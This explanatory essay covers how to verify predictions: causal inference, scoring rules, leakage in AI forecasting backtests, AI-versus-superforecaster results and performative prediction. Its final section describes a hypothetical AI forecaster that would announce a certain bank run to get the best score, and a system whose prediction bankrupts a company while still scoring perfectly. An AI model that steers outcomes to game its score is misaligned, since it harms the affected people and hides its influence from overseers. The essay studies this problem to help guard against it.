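# Checking a Model's Predictions Against Outcomes and Randomized Experiments, and the Limits of Checking Counterfactual Claims

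## What can be checked about a prediction

A predictive model takes information about a case and returns a probability for some outcome, such as a patient recovering, a borrower repaying a loan, or rain falling tomorrow. To decide how far to trust the model, its users can compare its predictions with what happens. This works well for weather, because they can see whether it rained. It works less well for predictions about the results of a choice, because they can see only the results of the option that was chosen. Causal inference, a part of statistics and computer science with roots in philosophy, is the study of this problem.

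Suppose a hospital's model predicts that 60% of a group of patients will recover if treated and 40% will recover if not. The overseer, the person or body that must decide whether to trust the prediction, is the hospital's medical director. Each patient is either treated or not, so the director can only ever see one of the two outcomes for any one patient.

### Four kinds of claim

An invented example helps distinguish the possible meanings of that output. Suppose half the patients have a severe form of the disease and half a mild form. Without treatment, 20% of the severe cases and 60% of the mild ones recover, and treatment adds 20 percentage points in both groups. The model is then right that 60% of patients recover if everyone gets the treatment and 40% if nobody does. But the doctors currently treat all of the severe cases and none of the mild ones.

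A forecast gives the probability of an event that the overseer will be able to observe no matter what they do. The probability of recovery, for example, is written P(Y), where Y is recovery. If the doctors keep treating patients as they do now, the correct forecast for the whole group is 50%, the average of 40% for the severe cases, who are treated, and 60% for the mild cases, who are not.

A conditional prediction applies only to cases where some condition holds. If X is treatment and Y is recovery, P(Y | X) is the probability that a patient recovers, given that the patient had the treatment. It describes the patients who actually received the treatment, for whatever reason. At this hospital, the probability of recovery is 40% for treated patients and 60% for untreated patients.

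An interventional prediction is about what happens if someone sets the condition. Here, P(Y | do(X)) is the probability that a patient recovers if someone makes them have the treatment, whatever the doctors would otherwise have chosen. The model predicts a 60% chance of recovery with treatment and 40% without.

A counterfactual claim is about how a past case would have turned out under a different action. The expression P(Y_x | x', y') means "the probability that Y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x' and the outcome was in fact y'". The subscript is the hypothetical action, and the primes mark what actually happened. For example, the expression could represent the probability that an untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the treatment.

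An overseer can easily mistake whether the model's output is a conditional or an interventional prediction. The output is true as an interventional prediction but false as a conditional one, because treated patients at this hospital do worse than untreated ones.

### The outcome that is always missing

A patient's potential outcomes are the outcomes that patient would have under each possible action. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) uses Y_t(u) for the response of a unit u (a patient, a school pupil, a machine) to the treatment and Y_c(u) for its response to the alternative, the control. The effect of the treatment on that unit is the difference, Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

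Stef van Buuren, in *Need for individual causal effects*, gives an invented table of eight patients, listing the years each would live after a new kind of surgery and after the standard kind. Both columns are full, which is possible only because he made the patients up. If each patient has had one of the two operations, a hospital's version of the table has gaps:

| Patient | Surgery received | Years lived after new surgery | Years lived after standard surgery |
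| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| John | new | 14 | |
| Caren | standard | | 6 |
| Joyce | standard | | 4 |
| Robert | standard | | 5 |
| Ruth | standard | | 6 |
| Nick | standard | | 6 |
| Peter | new | 10 | |
| Torey | new | 9 | |

Every row has a blank, and adding patients only adds more rows with blanks. Joyce lived four years after the standard surgery. In the full table, she would have lived one year after the new surgery, but no hospital record could contain that number. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference: nobody can observe both responses on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit. The idea of an effect on an individual case is older, and Van Buuren, in *Problem of causal inference*, traces its first definition to the statistician Jerzy Neyman in 1923.

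Following Joyce for longer gives more information about what happened after the surgery she had, but none about what would have happened after the surgery she did not have.

Trying both treatments on the same person or object, one after the other, can show their effects if two assumptions hold. Holland calls the first temporal stability, which means that the response to the control does not depend on when the test takes place. The second is causal transience, which means that going through the control condition first does not change how the unit responds afterwards. A light switch normally satisfies both, so someone can learn what it does by looking at the lamp with the switch off and then with it on, unless the lamp was already flickering by itself. Holland contrasts this with a fourth grader who takes either a new year-long arithmetic course or the standard one. After a year of either,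 the child is older and knows more arithmetic, and so cannot start the other course as the same pupil.

Like the fourth grader, patients mostly cannot be returned to their earlier state, because the disease advances or clears up, and some patients die. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2024) point out in *Counterfactual Realizability and Decision-Making* that even an antidote that removes a drug from the body does not undo every change, since the patient may have developed a tolerance or changed in some way no one measured. They therefore treat a second attempt as a test on a new unit, and adopt a formal rule that each unit passes through a given mechanism at most once.

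Another approach is to find a second patient so similar to the first that one can stand in for the other. Laboratory scientists do this with carefully prepared samples. Holland accepts the practice but notes that careful preparation makes the assumption that the samples are the same plausible without proving it. The assumption is much less plausible for two people with the same diagnosis than for two samples from one batch.

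The blank cell matters to an overseer because advice compares actions. A prediction that 60% of patients will recover if treated is no argument for treating anyone without an estimate of how many would recover untreated. If that estimate were 70%, the comparison would favor not treating. Holland defines the effect of a cause as always relative to another cause. Every recommendation therefore includes a claim about the action not taken, and an overseer who always follows the advice collects no outcomes that bear on that claim.

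### When sicker patients get the treatment

Using averages partly solves this problem. The average of the individual differences equals the difference between the two column averages, so each column's average can be estimated from a different group of patients. But the two groups must be similar. In the table above they are not, because each patient received whichever surgery suited them better. The filled cells average 11 years after the new surgery and 5.4 after the standard one, which makes the new surgery look better by 5.6 years, although in van Buuren's full table it shortens life by two years on average.

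At the imaginary hospital, the error is in the opposite direction. The records show recovery in 40% of treated and 60% of untreated patients, while the true interventional figures are 60% with treatment and 40% without. Holland shows that when treatment has the same effect on everyone, the apparent effect equals the true effect plus the difference the two groups would have shown without treatment. Here the apparent effect is 20 + (20 − 60) = −20 percentage points. This distortion is called confounding, and it arises because severity influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. A director who stopped the treatment because of these records would see recovery fall from 50% to 40%, whereas treating everyone would have raised it to 60%.

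Reversals of this kind occur in real records. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig and colleagues, 1986) compares open surgery for kidney stones with percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients and the puncture method in 83% of another 350. *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews* (Glymour, 2026) breaks down the same results by stone size. The last row below reweights them to give both methods the same mix of stone sizes.

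| Stones | Open surgery | Puncture method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2 cm | 93.1% of 87 patients | 86.7% of 270 patients |
| 2 cm and over | 73.0% of 263 patients | 68.8% of 80 patients |
| All, as treated | 78.0% | 82.6% |
| All, same mix of sizes | about 83% | about 78% |

Open surgery did better on both small and large stones but worse overall, because doctors used it for most of the large stones. The reweighted row estimates P(Y | do(X)) only if size was the only factor that influenced both the choice of method and the result. The table doesn't show whether it was, and doctors may also have considered age or general health.

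*Safety and efficacy of digoxin* (Ziff, Lane and colleagues, 2015) pooled observational studies of the heart drug digoxin and randomized trials, which assign treatment by chance. In the observational studies that gave raw counts, 26.0% of patients on digoxin died, compared with 18.8% of patients not taking it. Before adjustment, the pooled risk of death was 1.76 times as high on the drug. Some excess was expected because doctors had learned to use digoxin in sicker patients. Statistical adjustment for the recorded differences reduced the ratio to 1.61, and comparing patients matched on their likelihood of getting the drug reduced it to 1.18. In seven randomized trials, the ratio was 0.99.

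Not all of that drop is due to confounding. The trials enrolled only people with heart failure, and in observational studies limited to heart failure or atrial fibrillation the unadjusted ratio was already lower, at 1.33. Still, an overseer who had only the observational records, even carefully adjusted ones, would have thought the drug raised the risk of death. The trials showed neither harm nor benefit in deaths. The drug does seem to help on a broader outcome, which combines cardiovascular death with a first episode of worsening heart failure. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported a pooled analysis of three placebo-controlled trials of digoxin and the closely related drug digitoxin, with 9,013 patients. According to PACE-CME (2026), a medical education service, the drugs cut the risk of this combined outcome by 15%, mostly by preventing the worsening episodes.

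### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these kinds of claim in a hierarchy. In his note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, the bottom level is association, or seeing, written P(Y | X), and it includes plain forecasts. The next level is intervention, or doing, written P(Y | do(X)). The top level is counterfactuals, or imagining. Questions that sound almost alike can belong to different levels. "If I take aspirin, will my headache go?" is a question about an intervention, while "Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?" is about a counterfactual.

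Someone who can answer counterfactual questions about a system can also answer interventional ones, but data from a lower level are generally not enough to answer questions at a higher one. A shop, for example, cannot predict from sales records alone what will happen if it doubles a price, because customers will react to the change. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost all systems, in a precise mathematical sense, even complete data from one level leave questions at the levels above it undetermined, so a bigger sample does not help. Outside knowledge of how the system works can help answer those questions, such as knowing that stone size influenced the choice of surgery.

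An imaginary drug whose workings are fully specified illustrates the levels. A quarter of the population has a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and it reaches mostly resistant patients because doctors prescribe it for a symptom that only they show. Among people who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. If everyone took it, 25% would survive; if nobody did, 40% would. So the drug looks helpful in the observed survival rates but is harmful as a general policy. A question at the top level is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug, and the answer is about 2%.

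Hospital records could confirm the first pair of figures, and a randomized trial could confirm the second. Bareinboim and colleagues could calculate the 2% because they wrote the equations themselves, but they say that no conceivable experiment could sample it directly, since patients who have died cannot then be given the drug.

### What it takes to verify a claim

Verifying a prediction means comparing it with a result that could have shown it to be wrong. A match does not count if the prediction would have fit any outcome.

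By this standard, the medical director can learn very little from one patient's outcome, because a 60% chance of recovery is consistent with either recovery or failure. A hundred treated patients provide a better test. If each has a 60% chance of recovery, and one patient's recovery does not affect another's, about 60 should recover, with chance typically shifting the count by about five either way. Fifty-seven recoveries would be unremarkable, but 35 would be very hard to reconcile with the model.

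How those hundred patients were chosen for treatment determines which claim their results test. If doctors chose them, the result bears on P(Y | X), and at the imaginary hospital it would be near 40 and seem to refute a model that is right about P(Y | do(X)). If a lottery chose them from all the patients, the result bears on the interventional claim. In both cases, the result tests only the 60% prediction, because testing the 40% prediction requires untreated patients chosen by the same lottery.

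A recovery after treatment does not confirm that the treatment caused it, because some patients would have recovered anyway and the records don't distinguish them from those the treatment saved. Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, call a counterfactual testable if its probability can be worked out from experiments. Some claims about groups are testable in this sense. Without further assumptions, though, trial results can only put bounds on the share of treated patients whom the treatment saved, because no experiment can both give one person the treatment and withhold it.

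## Scoring forecasts against what happened

If a model gives every patient the same probability of recovery, the overseer can check it by counting recoveries. Most forecasters give each case its own probability, so the overseer has to grade forecasts of 90%, 60% and 15% together. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a number, which the overseer can average over many cases.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

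Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability p, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score of that forecast is (p − y)², so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst score. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The logarithmic score is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p), which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is also 0, but worse forecasts get more negative scores.

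Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they really believe. For the Brier score, suppose the forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster's report, p, does not affect q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is lowest, at zero, when p = q. A doctor who believes a patient has a 70% chance of recovery therefore expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 70% and 0.25 if she reports 90%. The expected logarithmic score is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero at p = q, so the forecaster again does best by reporting q.

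The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 99% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and a forecast of 99.9999% gets 1.00, which is hardly worse. Their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −13.8, and a forecast of 100% would score minus infinity. This heavier penalty suits an overseer who worries about rare disasters, but it also makes the logarithmic score sensitive to errors in the recorded outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that if testers record a constant share of outcomes wrongly, forecasters can gain by reporting less extreme probabilities than they believe.

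Some studies also report accuracy, the share of forecasts that fell on the right side of 50%. An honest forecast maximizes expected accuracy, but so does any other forecast on the same side of 50%. For example, someone who believes an event is 51% likely can report 99% without lowering their expected accuracy. Accuracy is therefore not strictly proper, unlike the Brier and logarithmic scores.

### Calibration, resolution and the base rate

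An average Brier score mixes several things that an overseer may want to know separately. To split it up, group the N cases by forecast. In group k there are n_k cases with the forecast p_k, and the event happened in a share o_k of them. If o is the share over all cases, then

average Brier score = (1/N) Σ n_k(p_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(o_k − o)² + o(1 − o).

The sum containing p_k is the calibration error, which measures the gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, which is large when the forecaster separates likely cases from unlikely ones. The last term, the base-rate uncertainty, depends only on how common the event was.

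Here is an invented set of 20 rain forecasts:

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days | Sum of squared errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 1 × 0.49 + 9 × 0.09 = 1.30 |
| 70% | 10 | 9 | 9 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.49 = 1.30 |

The average score is 2.60/20 = 0.13. It rained on half the days, so the base-rate uncertainty is 0.25. In each group the forecast missed the observed frequency by 20 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.2² = 0.04. The observed frequencies of 10% and 90% are each 40 points from 50%, so the resolution is 0.4² = 0.16. Calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.04 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.13, which matches the average score.

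This forecaster was good at telling wet days from dry ones but gave probabilities too close to 50%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would have lowered the score to 0.09. Someone who said 50% every day would have had perfect calibration but a score of 0.25, so calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster is useful.

Paleka and colleagues give a clearer example, with 100 cardinals eligible to become pope. One forecaster gives each a 1% chance and is perfectly calibrated. A second gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the others. The second forecaster is more discerning but has worse calibration, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. Their Brier score is still better, at about 0.0085 against 0.0099 (lower is better).

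The base-rate term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across question sets. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate scores 0.25 on coin tosses but 0.0475 on events that happen 5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. A forecaster who answers the rare-event questions perfectly but gives only the base rate for coin tosses averages about 0.125. Another who gives only the base rate for rare events but gets the coin-toss score down to 0.15 averages about 0.10, and so ranks higher. An overseer who cares mostly about rare failures should score those questions separately.

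### How many outcomes a test needs

The underconfidence in the rain example could be partly luck. If the chance of rain on the "70%" days really was 70%, nine or more of the ten would be wet about 15% of the time. The probability that both the mostly wet group and the mostly dry group would differ that much from their forecasts is about 2%.

If an event has probability q and the cases are independent, its observed frequency in n cases has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). For the hundred patients who each had a 60% chance of recovery, that is 4.9 percentage points. Reducing it to one point takes 2,400 cases, because halving the error requires four times as much data. The overseer needs this many cases for each probability, so a test that spreads 500 questions over ten forecast levels, from 5% to 95%, can measure the frequency at each level only to within several points.

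Small probabilities are even harder to check. Suppose the hospital's model puts the chance of a dangerous reaction to a drug below 1 in 1,000. If the true chance were exactly 1 in 1,000, the probability that none of n patients had the reaction would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 patients. The medical director therefore needs about 3,000 patients without a reaction to support the claim at the usual 95% confidence level. If one patient has the reaction, the number needed rises to about 4,700. A hundred patients without a reaction rule out only rates above about 3%, and a drug with a true rate of 1 in 200, five times the claimed limit, would cause no reactions among 100 patients 61% of the time.

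A single event gives little evidence for one moderate forecast over another. If Ann gave an event an 80% chance and Ben gave it 60%, and it happens, the evidence favors Ann by a ratio of only 4 to 3. Extreme forecasts are easier to discredit. If Ben had said 0.1%, the ratio would be 800 to 1.

These calculations assume independent cases, but the answers to questions about politics or the economy often depend on each other. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on one election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, but the gambler has a half chance of ranking first. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty gives the best expected score but not necessarily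 the best chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who admitted structuring answers to maximize the chance of winning. They recommend testing over several separate periods so that no single event decides the ranking. Simulated periods can be rerun, but real ones happen only once.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, the tester collects forecasts before the outcomes occur, so the answers cannot have leaked. But a question about next year takes a year to score, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

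Most researchers therefore also use backtests. They pick a past date, such as June 2024, limit the system to information from before then, and ask it about events that have happened since. This can produce thousands of scored forecasts in a day. The test is fair only if no information about the outcomes reaches the system, and Paleka and colleagues found that such information gets through in several ways.

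The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a tester uses that question in 2025 because it has been settled. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer must be "no", and a model that has worked out when the test is taking place can get it right without any forecasting skill. Similarly, a dataset published by Danny Halawi and colleagues in 2024 includes a question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Since the question was settled long before that date, the answer must be "yes". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of that dataset consisted of questions settled early in this way, and that at least 10% of another dataset was trivial for similar reasons.

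Questions written from old news reports can also give away their answers, because newspapers mostly cover things that happened. One asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On yes-or-no questions from the same dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80% right by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

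Many forecasting systems search the web, which can also expose them to information from after the chosen forecast date. To prevent this, testers limit the search to pages from before that date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this filtering in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 settled questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each through Google's date filter, then did the same with DuckDuckGo. A language model graded every page for information from after the cutoff.

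At least one page gave a major clue for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, and at least one page stated the answer for 41% on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some of the leaks were easy to miss. The text of a 2016 article about North Korean missiles leaked nothing, but a sidebar mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which strongly suggested that there was no war by 2024.

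El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaks improved forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The forecasting model averaged a Brier score of 0.244 without any search results, 0.242 with only clean pages, and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues or the answer. So for this model, nearly all the apparent benefit of searching came from leaks. The same model graded the pages and made the forecasts, so its misreadings could affect both, though its grades agreed fairly well with human ones on a sample of 134 pages.

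Testers can add more barriers. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes four: a date filter on the search engine, a language model that discards leaking pages, date limits on other data tools, and a block on the websites that settle the questions. But these filters don't correct the ranking of results. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. Today's search engine had picked out old pages that matter in hindsight. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a frozen copy of the web instead, but the bias could return if a live engine ranks the frozen pages.

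The outcome can also reach a model through its training data. Developers publish a cutoff date for each model as guidance for users, but they don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for one version of GPT-4o. Asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023, the model replied that there was no public record of one. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. They could not rule out a lucky guess, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a firmer limit, provided the developer doesn't later add news to the model's standing instructions.

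### Measuring how much leaked

The usual check for leaked training data compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. If it does much better on the earlier ones, testers suspect that it learned the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check does not work. The study scored five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score. A model has more relevant background for events soon after its cutoff than for events a year later, and this legitimate advantage produces the same gap in scores as leakage.

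Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone show only that leakage's effect on a score lies within a wide range. Adding more questions would not narrow that range. If a backtest gives an average Brier score of 0.10, the score without leakage could be anywhere from 0.10 to 1.

Narrowing this range takes outside information, and Zhang and Stadie suggest two sources. One is the training cutoff, if the tester knows it. Honest performance should change gradually across that date, so a sudden jump in errors just after it suggests leakage just before it. The other is a comparison model that cannot have seen the answers and whose honest performance fades with time at the same rate. Any extra advantage the tested model has on older questions is then leakage. A poorly matched comparison model makes this estimate misleading. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5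 Turbo as the comparison, the estimated leakage for one model rose to 0.055.

To test these methods, the researchers deliberately leaked outcomes into a model's training data. They trained two copies of the model on nearly identical text about 988 forecasting questions, but only one copy's documents stated the outcomes. They randomly varied the number of such documents from 0 to 64 per question. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no such documents, but on questions with 64, the copy that had read the outcomes scored 0.063 better.

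Even a small leak of information about the outcome can improve a Brier score a lot, because the score squares the error. Suppose a model would forecast 40% without the leak and the event happens, for a score of 0.36. If the model partly remembers a news report of the event and its forecast moves halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls by three quarters, to 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among leading models, a jump of 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at the December 2025 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Comparisons with a matched model showed no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged. But those comparisons could have missed leakage below roughly 0.05 to 0.10, and leakage of that size is more than enough to change a ranking.

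Another approach is to test directly whether a model remembers the outcomes. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave language models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They measured how often a model ranked a strong quarter above a weak one, which guessing would do half the time. Models trained only on text from before the events scored up to 64%, apparently by using general associations with dates and eras. Six of seven modern models beat a reference model of this kind on the same questions. But when Arunkumar and colleagues used the models to help forecast growth over 50 quarters, the ones that could have memorized outcomes reduced the forecast error by a few percent at most, and the test could reliably detect only differences of about 9% or more. An overseer with a short series of outcomes could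 therefore fail to see from the forecast scores that a model had memorized them.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

Live tests avoid these problems, and two of them compare AI systems with skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which has 500 questions per round. Half are "dataset" questions generated from sources such as stock prices and conflict statistics, and half are "market" questions taken from forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on events. ForecastBench compares the AI systems with a group of superforecasters, who have consistently strong records in earlier forecasting competitions.

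*ForecastBench* (2025) originally reported a Brier score of 0.096 for the superforecasters' median forecast, 0.121 for the general public and 0.122 for the best model. A later post from the Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, after the benchmark's sample had changed. It projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

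By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters on this measure, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best, from the company Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

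A high p-value means the data did not reveal a difference, which can happen with a small or noisy sample even when a difference exists. FRI cautioned that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment used to compare them with newer systems on different questions becomes less reliable over time. The intervals also overlap substantially, so the results fit parity better than an AI lead. FRI announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

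In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objected to the frozen baseline. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work, while AI developers had two years to improve their systems. Good Judgment also complained that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data questions. The company has a commercial interest in human forecasters doing well, but FRI concedes the point about the baseline's age in its caveats.

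The other criticism is that ForecastBench supplies a recent market price with each market question, and a market price is already a good forecast. Good Judgment pointed to an earlier FRI finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A system could do very well by repeating the price, which an overseer could look up without it.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis from August 2026, compared the accuracy of 527 entries with the market's. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate. This standard is slightly harder than copying the price given with the questions, because it uses the market price from ten days later, when the forecasts were due.

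Dominus also calculated the score for simply repeating the older price. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which Epoch AI, a research group, describes as running from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. On that scale, repeating the price would earn 70.9:

| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
| --- | --- |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
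| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024 forecasts) | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 76.6 |

About three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard scored no better than repeating the market price would have. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the prices, seem to have added something. Both beat even the fresher price when tested individually, though neither result is statistically significant after correcting for 527 tests, and the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 settled market questions. A good independent forecaster would often agree with the market, so resemblance to a price is also weak evidence about how a system works. FRI had already reported that its best models on market questions had access to the crowd's forecast. It scores these questions against the market so that only forecasters who outperform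 the market rank above it.

Metaculus's FutureEval contest avoids the frozen baseline by having professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same questions in the same season. According to Metaculus, ten professionals in the spring 2026 round had three days for each of 99 shared questions and could discuss them. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten bots for the team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared ones could not affect the selection.

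For an event that happens, the logarithmic score is 100 × ln(b/h), where b is the bot team's probability and h is the human team's. A negative average means the humans did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
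| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6, worked out from the p-value |

A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the professionals gave it. At −0.26 the figure is 99.7%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for the −0.26 gap, so the season gives no evidence that either team was better. A gap of several points in either direction would also fit the data, so the result does not establish that the teams were equal. The bots' improvement since mid-2025 is much larger than the noise. Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large leads in earlier seasons as support for its case, and those leads have since disappeared.

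Individual results still favored people somewhat. Wilson found that when everyone competed individually, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The choice of bots also mattered a great deal, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the professionals. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August 2026 in a separate Metaculus tournament open to people and AI systems.

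FutureEval's questions all have answers within a few months, so a new comparison is possible every season. Forecasts about events five or ten years away would take that long to score, and the tests so far provide no direct evidence of their accuracy.

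## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. A rain forecast does not affect the weather, but a warning about a disease can make people stay at home, and a forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money. Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of automated credit scoring, where customers rearrange their finances to suit the model until the model no longer works.

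### A warning that prevents an outbreak

Suppose health officials ask a model how likely an outbreak is. If the public reads no warning, the probability is 80%. If the public reads a warning that puts the probability at p, people take precautions, and the probability becomes

f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

A model's prediction of an 80% chance of an outbreak would be correct if nobody read it. But people read it and act on it, which lowers the probability to 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32. After many such warnings, the officials would see outbreaks only 32% of the time and might conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

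To be right after publication, the model must announce a p for which f(p) = p. Here that means 1.6p = 0.8, so p is 50%. A prediction that is still correct after people react to it is called self-consistent, or a fixed point.

| Forecast | Who reads it | Probability of an outbreak | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | nobody | 80% | 0.16 |
| 80% | the public | 32% | 0.45 |
| 50% | the public | 50% | 0.25 |

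The self-consistent answer scores 0.25, the same as a 50% forecast on a coin toss, so a model that predicts exactly how people will react scores no better than one with no information.

Social scientists long debated whether a correct public prediction is possible. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, with proving in 1954 that such a prediction exists if the outcome responds smoothly to the forecast. For a yes-or-no event, let f(p) be the event's probability when the public forecast is p. Because f(p) cannot be below 0 when p is 0 or above 1 when p is 1, an unbroken curve must meet the line f(p) = p.

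If people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. In this example, many cases always occur without distancing and never occur with it, so any forecast above 50% leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. Boeken and colleagues' solution is to forecast separately for each decision, which here means forecasting many cases without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts are correct whatever the policymakers do, because the forecast affects cases only through their decision.

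### Answers that make themselves true

A forecast can also push the outcome towards itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast p to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

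The product is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so publishing any of these forecasts makes it correct. The bank will probably survive if the newspaper prints 10% and probably fail if it prints 90%.

Forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score doesn't favor the less harmful forecast. The best score comes from forecasting 100%, which makes the probability of a run 94.6% and gives an expected score of 0.054. A forecaster that minimized only its expected score would therefore announce that a run was certain, even though the bank would have had a 90% chance of surviving if the forecast had been 10%.

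A perfect score does not show that a forecaster had no influence on the outcome. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a trusted system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. The prediction bankrupts the company, and the system gets the same perfect score it would have received if the company had been going to fail anyway. To tell these two cases apart, the overseer would need to know what would have happened after a different announcement, but the system can make only one announcement in each case.

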